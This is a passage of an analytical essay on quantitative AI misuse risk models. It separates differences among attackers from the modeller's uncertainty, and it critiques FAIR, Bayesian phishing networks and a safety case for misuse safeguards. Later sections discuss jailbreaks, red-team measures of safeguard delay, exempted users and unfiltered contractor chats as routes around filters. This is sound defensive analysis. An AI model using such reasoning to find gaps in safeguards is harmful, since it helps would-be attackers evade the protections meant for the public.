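# Differences among would-be attackers in AI misuse risk models: variability, uncertainty and estimated uplift

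## Why a spread of attackers is not the same as doubt about the average attacker

An AI misuse risk model estimates how much harm people might cause on purpose with help from an AI system, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Such harms are often central to arguments about how widely to release AI systems and how to regulate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, describes a model that combines four estimates: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

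Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, say that the likelihood of misuse depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the AI system, and that all three are hard to determine. Attackers differ from one another, and the modeller also does not know what they are like. These are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because either can enter a model as a range of numbers instead of a single number. Confusing them can change an estimate of AI's effect severalfold.

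*Variability* is real difference between attackers, or between attempts, and it remains however much the modeller learns. *Uncertainty* is the modeller's ignorance of some fixed fact, and evidence can reduce it. Environmental regulators have used this distinction for decades, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) illustrates it with lead in drinking water. Some people drink more water than others, and a bigger survey can measure that variability more accurately, but it "cannot be reduced, only better characterized". A model may treat the fraction of swallowed lead that passes into the blood as a constant, but its value is uncertain because nobody knows it well. Engineers draw much the same distinction, calling variability *aleatory* uncertainty and ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*,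 Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) place aleatory uncertainty in the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty in the observer, and they complain that engineers still mix the two in their calculations.

The *attacker population* is everyone who might attempt the harm in question, with their spread of skill, resources and intent. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI system increases attack success, attack volume or harm. A modeller can state it as a ratio ("three times as many") or a difference ("18 more"), but both require a *baseline*, the level without the AI system. Goldstein and Sastry insist on this comparison because the AI system adds little if a simple web search already gives an attacker the same instructions.

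The four ideas have to be used together. Uplift compares totals over a population, so the modeller has to say who is in it. AI may help a beginner far more than an expert, so the spread within the population affects the total. And because hardly anyone has counted would-be attackers, most of the inputs are judgements that could be wrong.

### A population of 1,000 attackers

Suppose that 1,000 people each make one attempt at some attack. The numbers below are invented and round.

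| Type of attacker | Number | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 900 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 times |
| Trained | 90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3 times |
| Expert | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| All | 1,000 | | | 10.4 | 28.5 | 2.74 times |

AI raises the expected number of successes from 10.4 to 28.5, an uplift of 2.74 times, or 18.1 extra successes.

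Averaging the three group uplifts by headcount gives an overall uplift of 9.28 times, which is more than three times too high. In that average, 90% of the attackers get a tenfold uplift, 9% get a threefold one and 1% get 1.2. The tenfold uplift for novices applies to a very small baseline, since all 900 of them together would be expected to achieve only 0.9 successes without AI. The experts are 1% of the attackers but produce nearly half of the baseline successes, and AI barely changes their chances.

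The right weights are each group's share of the baseline successes. Write n for the number of people in a group, p for their chance of success without AI and q for their chance with it. Then

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g q_g}{\sum_g n_g p_g} \;=\; \sum_g \left(\frac{n_g p_g}{\sum_h n_h p_h}\right)\times\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

The left side is the overall uplift. On the right, the bracket is the group's share of baseline successes, and the last fraction is the group's own uplift. The two p's for each group cancel, so the right side reduces to the left. Novices have 8.65% of the baseline successes, trained attackers 43.27% and experts 48.08%. Multiplying these shares by the groups' uplifts of 10, 3 and 1.2 and adding the results gives an overall uplift of 2.74.

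Epidemiologists know this result from drug studies. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove it for any division of a population into groups. They also show that headcount weights generally fail for ratios, except in special situations such as when every group has the same ratio. Headcount weights do work for differences. AI adds 0.009 to a novice's chance of success and 0.1 to anyone else's, so the headcount average is 0.0181, and multiplying that by 1,000 attackers gives the 18.1 extra successes. Odds ratios (odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are harder to average than either, because the odds ratio for a whole population may not be any weighted average of the groups' odds ratios. In an invented trial that Huitfeldt and colleagues describe, a drug triples the odds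 of the outcome among men and also among women, but multiplies the odds in the whole population by only 2.83.

The ratio formula fails in a case that matters for misuse. If novices had no chance of success without AI, their uplift would be infinite and their weight zero. A modeller who dropped them from the average would get 2.05 times from the other two groups and leave out the novices' nine successes, all of which AI had made possible. The true ratio would be 28.5 over 9.5, or exactly 3. It is safer to add up the successes with and without AI separately, then divide one total by the other. Huitfeldt and colleagues also recommend this because it works for any measure of effect.

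The *average attacker* is an imagined attacker with the population's mean values, here a 1.04% chance of success without AI and a 2.85% chance with it. A thousand such people would produce the correct totals of 10.4 and 28.5 expected successes, but nobody in the population resembles this person. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) warns that if men and women respond very differently to some exposure, a decision that suits a person midway between them may suit neither. A mean is also hard to estimate without some idea of the extremes. If this example had 20 experts instead of ten, the attacker at the 95th percentile of skill would still be a trained one with a 5% chance of success, but the expected successes without AI would rise from 10.4 to 15.4. An analyst who had carefully studied only the bottom 95% of attackers could therefore be wrong about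 the average by about half.

### The same percentages as ignorance

The same percentages can instead describe the modeller's doubt about the whole group. In this case, the modeller knows that all 1,000 attackers will come from one online community whose members have about the same skill, but does not know which community. The modeller gives a 90% chance that they are all novices, 9% that they are all trained and 1% that they are all experts.

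The expected number of successes is the same as for the mixed population. Without AI, there would be 1 expected success from novices, 50 from trained attackers or 500 from experts, and weighting these by 90%, 9% and 1% gives 10.4. The same calculation with AI (10, 150 or 600) gives 28.5. A modeller who reports only these means, or their ratio of 2.74, will therefore report the same figures in both cases.

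The uplift is now a fixed but unknown number, with a 90% probability of being 10 times. The figure of 9.28, which was simply a mistake for the mixed population, is now the average of the modeller's beliefs about the ratio. It is still the wrong number for calculating expected harm, because most of that harm comes from the unlikely cases where the attackers are skilled and the ratio is small.

The chance that nobody succeeds in a year differs even more between the two cases. In the mixed population without AI, all 900 novices, all 90 trained attackers and all ten experts would have to fail. The probability of that is 0.999<sup>900</sup> × 0.95<sup>90</sup> × 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0004%. It is so low partly because the ten experts would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. If all the attackers are of one unknown type, there is a 90% chance that they are novices, and 1,000 novices would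 all fail with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. The other two types add almost nothing, so the overall chance that nobody succeeds is about 33%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same effect in a calculation about extraterrestrial life. In their toy model, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 expected civilisations and a 3.7 × 10<sup>-44</sup> probability of having none. When they drew the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number is 100 either way. The strong effect on the chance of an empty galaxy arises because the unknown factors are the same for every star, so a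 low value makes life less likely around all of them at once. If the factors varied independently from star to star, the chance of an empty galaxy would stay near 10<sup>-44</sup>.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 attackers as to the stars. If they are a mixed population of known make-up, the number of baseline successes varies only because of how individual attempts turn out, and its standard deviation is 2.8. If they are all of one unknown type, individual attempts contribute the same variance (7.7), but not knowing the type adds another 2,618, which raises the standard deviation to 51. Reliability engineers call the link that shared ignorance creates between estimates "state-of-knowledge" dependence, and *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes it from dependence between the events themselves.

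The same evidence should also change the modeller's beliefs by different amounts in the two cases. Suppose the first attacker succeeds without AI. In the mixed population, this person is probably an expert or a trained attacker, and the next attacker's chance of succeeding without AI stays at about 1%. If everyone is of the same unknown type, the success is strong evidence about all of them. By Bayes' rule, the modeller should now assign a probability of 8.65% to their all being novices, 43.27% to trained attackers and 48.08% to experts, and the next attacker's chance rises to 26%. These probabilities are the same as the earlier baseline-success weights, so the modeller's expected uplift ratio falls from 9.28 to 2.74 after a single observation.

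It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take real differences between people for disagreement about one number. Bailar and Bailer, in *Common Themes at the Workshop on Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, a report on a 1998 meeting, imagine several studies of a carcinogen that find anything from 5 to 45 cases per thousand people exposed. In their example, the risk is 50 per thousand for people who lack a certain enzyme and zero for everyone else. The results look like a ninefold uncertainty because the studies recruited different proportions of the two groups. Trials of AI assistance could scatter for the same reason. With the invented figures above, a perfectly accurate trial on novices would find an uplift of 10 times, one on equal numbers of novices and trained people 3.1, and one on equal numbers of trained people and experts 1.4. Averaging the three results, or drawing an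 error bar around them, would not describe novices, trained people or experts.

### Luck from attempt to attempt

So far each attacker has made one attempt, which leaves out a third source of spread, luck. Luck here means the difference in outcomes between attempts that had the same chance of success. Van Daalen and Caswell (2020) write of animal populations in *Variance as a life history outcome*, "Individuals vary in traits or in luck". In *Lifetime reproductive output*, a study in the same field, individuals who all face identical rates of survival and reproduction still end up with very different numbers of offspring.

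Luck and skill can be impossible to tell apart from one round of attempts. Suppose 1,000 attackers try once and about 100 succeed. Perhaps a tenth of them can always succeed and the rest never can, or perhaps everyone has a 10% chance on each try. If they all try five times, the expected number of successful attempts is 500 in both cases, but the number of people who succeed at least once differs. If ability is fixed, the same 100 people succeed every time. If success is luck, each attacker has a 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, chance of failing all five times, so about 410 people succeed at least once.

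This matters for AI misuse because AI may let people try more often. Murray and colleagues estimate attempts per attacker separately from the number of attackers, partly to allow for faster attacks. If an AI system only raised the number of tries per attacker from one to five, the number of people who succeed at least once would stay the same when success depends on fixed ability, and would roughly quadruple when it depends on luck.

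Engineers usually use "aleatory" to cover both luck and differences between individuals. This is convenient when modelling a bridge, but less so when modelling a population of attackers who learn, give up or try again. Bailar and Bailer also raise a more basic objection to the whole classification, against their own example. In a deterministic universe, every person's risk would be either zero or one, and apparent chance would only be ignorance of the details. Whether something counts as heterogeneity or uncertainty then depends on what the analyst knows. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, largely accept this and define the terms pragmatically. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

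The objection seems right as philosophy, but it barely affects the arithmetic. A modeller can set the metaphysics aside and ask which attackers and attempts share each unknown. A fact about the attack itself, such as whether a published method works at all, is the same for everyone. Skill differs between attackers but stays the same across one person's attempts, at least over a short period. Luck varies independently from one attempt to the next. A "10% chance of success" could describe any of these. If 1,000 attackers make one attempt each, it could mean that there is a 10% chance they all succeed and a 90% chance none do, that 100 of them are skilled enough to succeed and 900 are not, or that each has an independent 10% chance. The expected number of successes is 100 in all three cases.

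### Outputs that depend on the distinction and outputs that do not

For the 1,000 attackers, the two readings compare as follows.

| Output | Mixed population | One unknown type |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without AI | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Expected successes with AI | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Ratio of expected successes | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Most likely uplift ratio | 2.74 | 10 |
| Chance of no success without AI | 0.0004% | 33% |
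| Chance of no success with AI | practically zero | 0.004% |
| Chance of more than 100 successes without AI | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of more than 100 successes with AI | practically zero | 10% |

The first three rows agree because expected harm is a sum over attackers. For pollution, the National Research Council says that if risk rises in proportion to exposure and the only question is how many cancers to expect, the average exposure is enough and the spread around it does not matter. Similarly, a regulator who compares only the expected annual damage from two AI systems can treat variability and uncertainty alike, provided the means are right. That is a major condition because, as the National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability* points out, assessors often cannot estimate an average population risk without knowing how risk varies among individuals.

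The other rows differ, and they may be the ones that matter for severe harms. On the unknown-type reading, AI raises the chance of more than 100 successes from 1% to 10%. An analyst who assumed the mixed population would miss this risk entirely.

In most real cases, the attackers are a mixture and the modeller is also unsure of the mixture. Suppose the modeller knows the numbers of novices and trained attackers, but there are equally likely to be no experts or 20. The expected successes are still 10.4 and 28.5, but the uplift is 4.2 times with no experts and 2.2 times with 20. Uncertainty about the presence of 20 people therefore changes the uplift by a factor of nearly two. A two-level simulation separates uncertainty about the mixture from the differences within it.

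The distinction affects even expected harm when total harm is not simply the sum of the harm from each success. Suppose the first success does all the damage, either because it releases a pathogen that spreads by itself or because defenders then fix the weakness it exploited. Expected harm is then the damage multiplied by the chance of at least one success. For the mixed population, that chance is close to 100% with or without AI, so AI adds almost nothing to expected harm. If the attackers are all of one unknown type, AI raises the chance from 67% to nearly 100%, which increases expected harm by about half.

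## FAIR and Bayesian networks: one distribution for the attacker's capability

Companies had methods for quantifying cyber risk well before anyone modelled AI misuse. One of these, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), estimates how often attacks will cost an organisation money and how much each will cost. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes an open version in two documents. The *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard*, first published in 2009, defines the terms, and the *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* explains how to calculate with them.

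*Threat capability* is the force that an attacker can apply, counting time, resources and technology. Analysts state it as a percentile, so an attacker at the 70th percentile is more capable than 70% of potential attackers. *Resistance strength* uses the same scale. A password rule at the 80th percentile should stop every attacker up to that point. *Vulnerability* is the probability that an attack causes a loss, which is the probability that capability exceeds resistance:

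$$\text{Vuln} = \Pr(\text{TCap} > \text{RS})$$

An analyst with good records can estimate vulnerability without percentiles by dividing the number of past losses by the number of past attacks. Without such records, the analyst enters a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for both capability and resistance. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value of each at random, thousands of times, and vulnerability is the share of draws in which capability exceeds resistance. Multiplying vulnerability by the expected number of attacks in a year gives the expected number of losses that year.

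If the attackers were a random sample of all potential attackers, a control at the 80th percentile of capability would have a vulnerability of 20% by definition. Analysts need a range for capability because they usually study one *threat community*, a group of attackers with something in common, whose members may be more or less capable than attackers in general.

### One range with two meanings

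The Open Group explains the capability range in two ways. In the first, the range describes a population of attackers. Capability reflects the "variability" of their resources, skill, organisation and persistence, and the analyst should enter the lowest and highest skill that an attacker might have. In the second, given in a note to the same passage, the range also allows for "uncertainty" in using the percentile scale. The general advice on estimates is to choose a range with a 90% chance of containing the actual value. That advice suits doubt about a single number, but a varied population has no single capability to estimate.

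Analysts can remove some of the variability by putting different groups of attackers in separate scenarios. The Open Group tells them to consider this when groups differ greatly in capability or in how often they attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, this would separate the novices from the experts. Capability would still vary within each group, and the analyst might still be unsure where the group falls on the scale.

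In an invented example, a company faces 40 attacks a year, each by a different attacker, and its control is exactly at the 80th percentile. The analyst enters a minimum attacker capability of 50, a most likely value of 70 and a maximum of 90. The simplest distribution with those values is a triangle that peaks at 70, and 12.5% of its area lies above 80. Vulnerability is therefore 12.5%, and the company should expect five successful attacks a year.

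If the triangle describes how capability varies among attackers, one attacker in eight is good enough to beat the control, and about five of the 40 get through in a typical year. If it describes the analyst's uncertainty about a capability that all the attackers roughly share, there is a 12.5% chance that all 40 get through and an 87.5% chance that none do.

The same triangle can also combine the two. Suppose the typical attacker could be anywhere from the 60th to the 80th percentile, with every value equally likely, and individual attackers are spread evenly up to ten points either side of the typical attacker. Adding these two ranges gives exactly the triangle the analyst entered.

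| Output for 40 attacks | Attackers differ | Attackers alike, level unknown | Some of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no success | 0.5% | 87.5% | 52% |
| Chance of more than ten successes | 0.8% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Chance that the second attack succeeds if the first did | 12.5% | 100% | 33% |

The simulation gives a vulnerability of 12.5% in all three cases, because each draw covers a single attack and doesn't show whether the next attacker has the same capability. If the analyst's software then applies 12.5% to each attack independently, it will produce the results in the first column, whatever the analyst meant the distribution to represent. The Open Group makes a similar assumption in its standards, where FAIR's risk factors are "independently identically distributed". An analyst who used the distribution to express uncertainty about the typical attacker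 would then report a 0.8% chance of more than ten successes, although that uncertainty implies a chance of at least 12.5%.

### Adding AI to FAIR

Percentiles are an awkward scale for uplift because they only rank attackers against each other. If AI made every attacker better without changing their order, their capability percentiles would not change. The analyst would have to model the improvement as weaker resistance, because the same control would now stop a smaller share of attackers. If the analyst left resistance at the 80th percentile, the model would show no effect from AI.

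Suppose AI lowers the control in the example from the 80th percentile to the 70th. Vulnerability rises from 12.5% to 50%, an uplift of four times. If the attackers differ in capability, successes also rise fourfold, from five a year to 20. If they are all alike, the uplift cannot be fourfold. There is a 50% chance that they are below the 70th percentile and fail with or without AI, a 12.5% chance that they are above the 80th and succeed either way, and a 37.5% chance that they are in between and AI takes them from no successes a year to 40.

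The FAIR Institute, a separate body, maintains its own version of the method. Its *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) keeps threat capability and resistance strength but calls vulnerability "susceptibility". The institute has also argued that FAIR can "readily be adapted to AI-related risk" because it works with scenarios and ranges of probability.

FAIR's applications to AI have mostly dealt with other questions. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* lists five sources of risk from generative AI. Four concern a company's own use of AI, such as hosting a language model, and only the fifth, "Active Cyber Attack", is about attackers. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* estimates what a supplier's AI system could cost a company in fines and other losses. The Institute's *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification* applies FAIR to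 a US Federal Trade Commission case about the AI writing service Rytr, where the issue was financial harm to consumers.

For a company's ordinary decisions, a single range may well be enough. The Open Group recommends the simplest model that is accurate and "usefully precise", meaning that more precision would not change the decision. If each successful attack in the example costs $100,000, the average annual loss is $500,000 in all three columns of the table. A company choosing between two controls by their effect on average loss does not need to know which column is right.

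This defence applies only to the average. The Open Group also suggests reporting the loss that a company should stay within nine times out of ten. In the example, that figure is $800,000 if the attackers differ, $4 million if they are all alike and $1.6 million if there is some of both. A company that bought insurance or set aside reserves based on the $800,000 figure could need five times as much.

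### The attacker in a phishing network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow points from one variable to another that it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states. When an analyst learns the state of one node, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving away information or access. The final node in the example represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity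 Risks* (2025) also uses a Bayesian network, to estimate baseline risk.

Jackson and colleagues include a node for the attacker, "Threat-Actor Profile", among the variables for phishing, beside "Lure Credibility", "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Defense Detection Rate". They describe their networks as illustrative "toy" models, and they do not define the profile's states or give probabilities for them in the text.

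Their general instructions for filling in a node allow either reading. They want to combine experts' answers into one distribution that "represents the current state of expert opinion", which describes ignorance. But they also want to use historical data and threat intelligence, which can describe a population by showing how often different kinds of attackers turn up. They suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it were a sample of data, then updating it with real data from the field. The resulting table could mix ignorance with variation in the population, with no record of how much of each it contains.

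The network represents AI in other nodes, such as how well a model writes and how easily people can get access to it. A change in one of these alters the probabilities further along the arrows, including the chance that the email succeeds. The node for the volume of attacks also reflects differences between attackers. For that node, Jackson and colleagues suggest using studies of AI's uplift at different levels of expertise to estimate how many people would move up a level. That seems right, but an analyst would have to keep the volume node consistent with the attacker node, or they could count AI's help to novices twice.

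Jackson and colleagues criticise AI companies' risk thresholds for not specifying whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Their own attacker node needs to specify this too, as well as whether its percentages are shares of a population or degrees of belief.

### A node that reads 60% low skill, 40% high skill

Suppose the attacker node assigns 60% probability to low skill and 40% to high skill. These percentages are invented, but Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment with plausible success rates. Traditional phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while AI-automated ones got 54%, about the same as human experts. If we take 12% as the rate for low-skilled attackers and 54% for high-skilled ones, an email's average chance of success is 28.8% (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 54%).

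If 20 different attackers send one email each, the expected number of clicks for the year is 5.8, whether 60% and 40% are shares of a population or probabilities for one unknown skill level that all the attackers share. The rest of the forecast is quite different. The chance of more than ten clicks is 1.2% with population shares and 22% with a shared skill level. Nearly all of that 22% comes from the possibility that the attackers are highly skilled. The chance of no clicks is 0.1% with population shares and 4.7% with a shared skill level.

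As with the 1,000 attackers, one success should change the forecast for the next attacker only if they all share the same unknown skill. If the first email succeeds, the probability that its sender is highly skilled rises from 40% to 75%. The next sender's chance of success then rises from 28.8% to 43.5% if everyone has the same skill, and stays at 28.8% if the percentages are known shares of a population. (It would also be 43.5% for a second email from the same person on either reading, and skill can likewise link the steps within one attack.)

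A Bayesian network can represent both cases. For 20 emails, the analyst can draw one attacker node with arrows to all 20 outcomes, or 20 separate attacker nodes with one outcome each. Learning the outcome of one email changes the probabilities for the others only in the first network. FAIR's single capability range offers no equivalent choice. The Berkeley example is compatible with either network, because its final node concerns one employee and one email, and both networks give the same probability for a single attack. To forecast a year of phishing, an analyst would have to decide which nodes the emails share.

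That decision matters because Jackson and colleagues want analysts to update the network regularly as new incidents occur. They describe two from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. With one shared attacker node, the first case would lower the estimate of skill and the second would raise it again. It makes more sense to treat the two attackers as members of a varied population, with each case providing a little evidence about the mix of skill levels.

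To learn the proportion of skilled attackers, the analyst can add a node for it and draw arrows from that node to a separate node for each attacker. Suppose the proportion is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, which keeps the average at 40%. One successful email then raises the next sender's chance of success from 28.8% to 31%, much less than the increase to 43.5% when all attackers share the same skill.

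## A safety case for misuse safeguards: attackers who differ in patience but not in skill

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers by their patience, whereas FAIR and the phishing network describe them by their skill. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns *safeguards*, measures that stop people from getting harmful help from an AI assistant. They include training the assistant to refuse, filtering out dangerous questions and answers, and banning people who keep asking.

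AI companies already test safeguards with a *red team*, a group of people who try to get past them, but it is hard to base a decision on the results. Knowing that a skilled tester needs two days to defeat the safeguards, for example, doesn't settle whether the product is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues' work is meant to connect such tests to decisions about release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. They treat safeguards as a delay. Attackers will only spend so long on an attempt, so a long enough delay prevents some attacks.

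The model covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their work counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The safety case deals with everyone else through a separate claim that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Experts would have to support that claim.

### How the model turns time into risk

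Let a be the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, and f<sub>T</sub>(t) the distribution of the time that attackers invest. A curve p(t) gives the chance of success for an attacker who invests time t. Expected annual harm is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The modeller needs three versions of p(t): one for a world without the assistant, one for an assistant with no safeguards, and one for an assistant with them. Uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The paper's second equation, for harm with no assistant, prints the curve for the unsafeguarded one by mistake. Taken literally, it would compare an assistant with safeguards to the same assistant without them, and the uplift could never be positive.)

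The third curve comes from shifting the second:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the total time needed to get r of them past the safeguards. In an invented example, a novice who makes two requests a day needs 60 days to make 120 requests without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the chance of success on day 150 is the same as it would have been on day 60 without them.

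| Input | What the modeller enters | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, a | One number | Best estimate |
| Damage per success, D | One number | Best estimate |
| Time invested, f<sub>T</sub>(t) | A distribution | Variability between attackers |
| Chance of success, p(t) | One curve for all novices | Unclear |
| Requests per day, Q | One number | Best estimate |
| Delay from safeguards, E(r) | A random variable | A mixture |

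Only f<sub>T</sub> clearly represents variability. The success curve could describe novices who all have the same chance of success, or a mixture of people who would nearly always fail and a few who would usually succeed. The delay combines differences between red-team members, luck in finding a way past the safeguards, and uncertainty about how well the test matches real use.

### When patient attackers are also the skilled ones

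The formula for R looks as if it ignores skill, but it can be exactly right. Suppose each attacker has a skill level S as well as an amount of patience T. The average chance of success is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(T,S)] = \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\big[p(t,S)\mid T=t\big]\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

This is the same integral, provided that p(t) is the success rate of people who would choose to invest time t. If p(t) is instead the success rate of typical novices told to invest time t, the integral is wrong whenever patience and skill are correlated.

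In an invented example, half of all attackers persist for a year and the rest give up early with no chance of success. After a year's work, a skilled novice would succeed with probability 0.18 and an unskilled one with probability 0.02. Skilled and unskilled novices are equally common, so the average is 0.10. The model multiplies this average by the half who persist and gets 0.05. But if the skilled novices are the ones who persist, the true rate is half of 0.18, or 0.09. The missing 0.04 is the covariance between persisting and the probability of success after a year's work.

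More skilled attackers seem likely to be more patient, because people who are making progress have more reason to continue. But they could be less patient if they have better ways to spend a year.

Clymer and colleagues define p(t) as the chance of success "conditional on time invested", which fits the correct reading. But the numbers are hard to get. Experts who estimate how a novice would do after a year may well picture an ordinary novice, and trials usually give everyone the same amount of time. In one trial that Anthropic summarises in its February 2026 Risk Report, participants had two days to draft a plan. Such a trial can measure how much AI helps the people it recruits, but not which of them would have carried on for months.

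The error in the uplift can be larger than the error in the baseline and in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI assistant raises the chance of success after a year from 0.18 to 0.20 for skilled novices and from 0.02 to 0.16 for unskilled ones.

| Who persists for a year | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half (the model's estimate) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
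| Only the skilled | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Only the unskilled | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If only skilled attackers persist, the model's baseline is little more than half the true value, and its uplift estimate is four times too large.

Clymer and colleagues also use the same f<sub>T</sub> with and without AI, and assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires. An assistant that kept beginners from giving up would violate that assumption. If only the skilled would persist without AI but everyone would persist with it, the success rate would rise from 0.09 to 0.18, an uplift of 0.09, which is more than double the model's estimate.

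### An average delay can stop everyone or half of them

Suppose every attacker has 12 months and needs all 12 to succeed. Safeguards add an average delay of six months. If everyone faces that same delay, nobody has enough time left and the safeguards stop every attack. If half the attackers face no delay and the other half face 12 months, the average is still six months, but half the attacks go ahead.

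Using an average delay can also make safeguards look worse than they are. If attackers have 18 months and need 12, delaying all of them by six months stops nobody, but delaying half of them by 12 months and the rest not at all stops half. In general, spread in the delay raises risk where the success curve is bending upwards and lowers it where the curve is flattening out. For a harm that few novices have time to achieve, the curve is probably bending upwards, so an average delay will probably make the safeguards look too effective.

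Clymer and colleagues call E(r) a random variable and do not tell developers to use its average. A developer could calculate the success rate for each possible delay and average the results, but the equation for the shifted curve does not include that step, and an earlier step may already have lost the information it needs. The red-team exercise produces a curve for each member, showing how many of that person's requests have been answered after a given time, and the developer combines these curves into a single function. If one member gets every request answered at once and another never gets any answered, the average is half of the requests. An attacker who needed all the answers would then seem to have no chance, although half of the red team got everything. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the general point that how evaluators combine individual results determines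 what quantity they are estimating.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards at least once within a fixed number of attempts, which suits deadlines of this kind better. The randomness comes from how a simulated attacker and the AI system it is attacking behave, so the result reflects chance more than differences between people.

The harm prevented also depends on which attackers the safeguards delay. In the earlier example, skilled and unskilled novices had success rates of 0.18 and 0.02. If all of them have exactly the 12 months they need, any delay stops them. Delaying a random half of the attackers reduces the overall success rate from 0.10 to 0.05. Delaying only the unskilled half reduces it to 0.09, and delaying only the skilled half reduces it to 0.01. The safeguards therefore prevent 50%, 10% or 90% of the harm while stopping the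 same number of people.

Skill at carrying out an attack is different from skill at getting round safeguards. Anthropic separates the two in a draft scale for rating *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for bypassing an AI model's safeguards. One axis measures how much a jailbreak helps people who are already expert in cyberattacks, and another measures how much skill with language models it takes to use. The same people may still tend to have both skills. In a post about the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which presumably requires some knowledge of how such research is done.

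Some users face no delay. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report says that one life sciences company can exempt up to 10,000 users from the filters and that a few hundred other users have exemptions, in addition to a separate product for people with US security clearances. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that looks less deliberate, in which the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Few of these people are likely to be attackers, but a small chance that an attacker faces no delay can contribute more risk than a large chance of a long delay. A red team that tests only the public product will not detect this route.

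### Better than the average novice

The safety case needs a red team at least as good as the attackers, since otherwise it will overestimate the delay. Its formal claim, that individual red-team members are "more competent on average" than individual novices, is too weak to ensure this. Suppose 1,000 novices each have 12 months and need all 12 to succeed. Safeguards would delay 990 of them by 12 months and the other ten not at all, so the average delay is 11.9 months. Red-team members who all took six months to get past the safeguards would be much better than the average novice. A developer who used their result would conclude that no novice could succeed, but the ten who faced no delay could.

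An appendix sets a stricter standard, under which the contractors should be an "upper bound" on novices' skill at jailbreaking. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, and gives them whatever resources a novice might have. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others and lets members of the public compete for rewards. These measures should make the red team better than nearly all novices. Dropping the weakest contractors is also cautious because it shortens the estimated delay, but the remaining spread then describes selected professionals rather than novices.

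Attackers may also far outnumber the red team. If a red team of 20 had the same range of ability as 1,000 attackers, there would be a 98% chance that the most skilled of the 1,020 people was an attacker. If the whole red team came from the top 1% of that range, only about ten attackers would be of the same standard, and the chance would fall to a third. Careful hiring therefore helps a great deal, but it does not guarantee that the red team's ability is an upper bound on the attackers'. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by having the red team continue after release, when far more people will be looking for weaknesses, and by letting it use any jailbreaks those people publish.

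The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds can significantly change the results, and that finding no risk does not show that risk is low.

### One jailbreak can serve many attackers

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. As with the 1,000 attackers, this assumption affects the spread of possible outcomes but not the expected number of successes.

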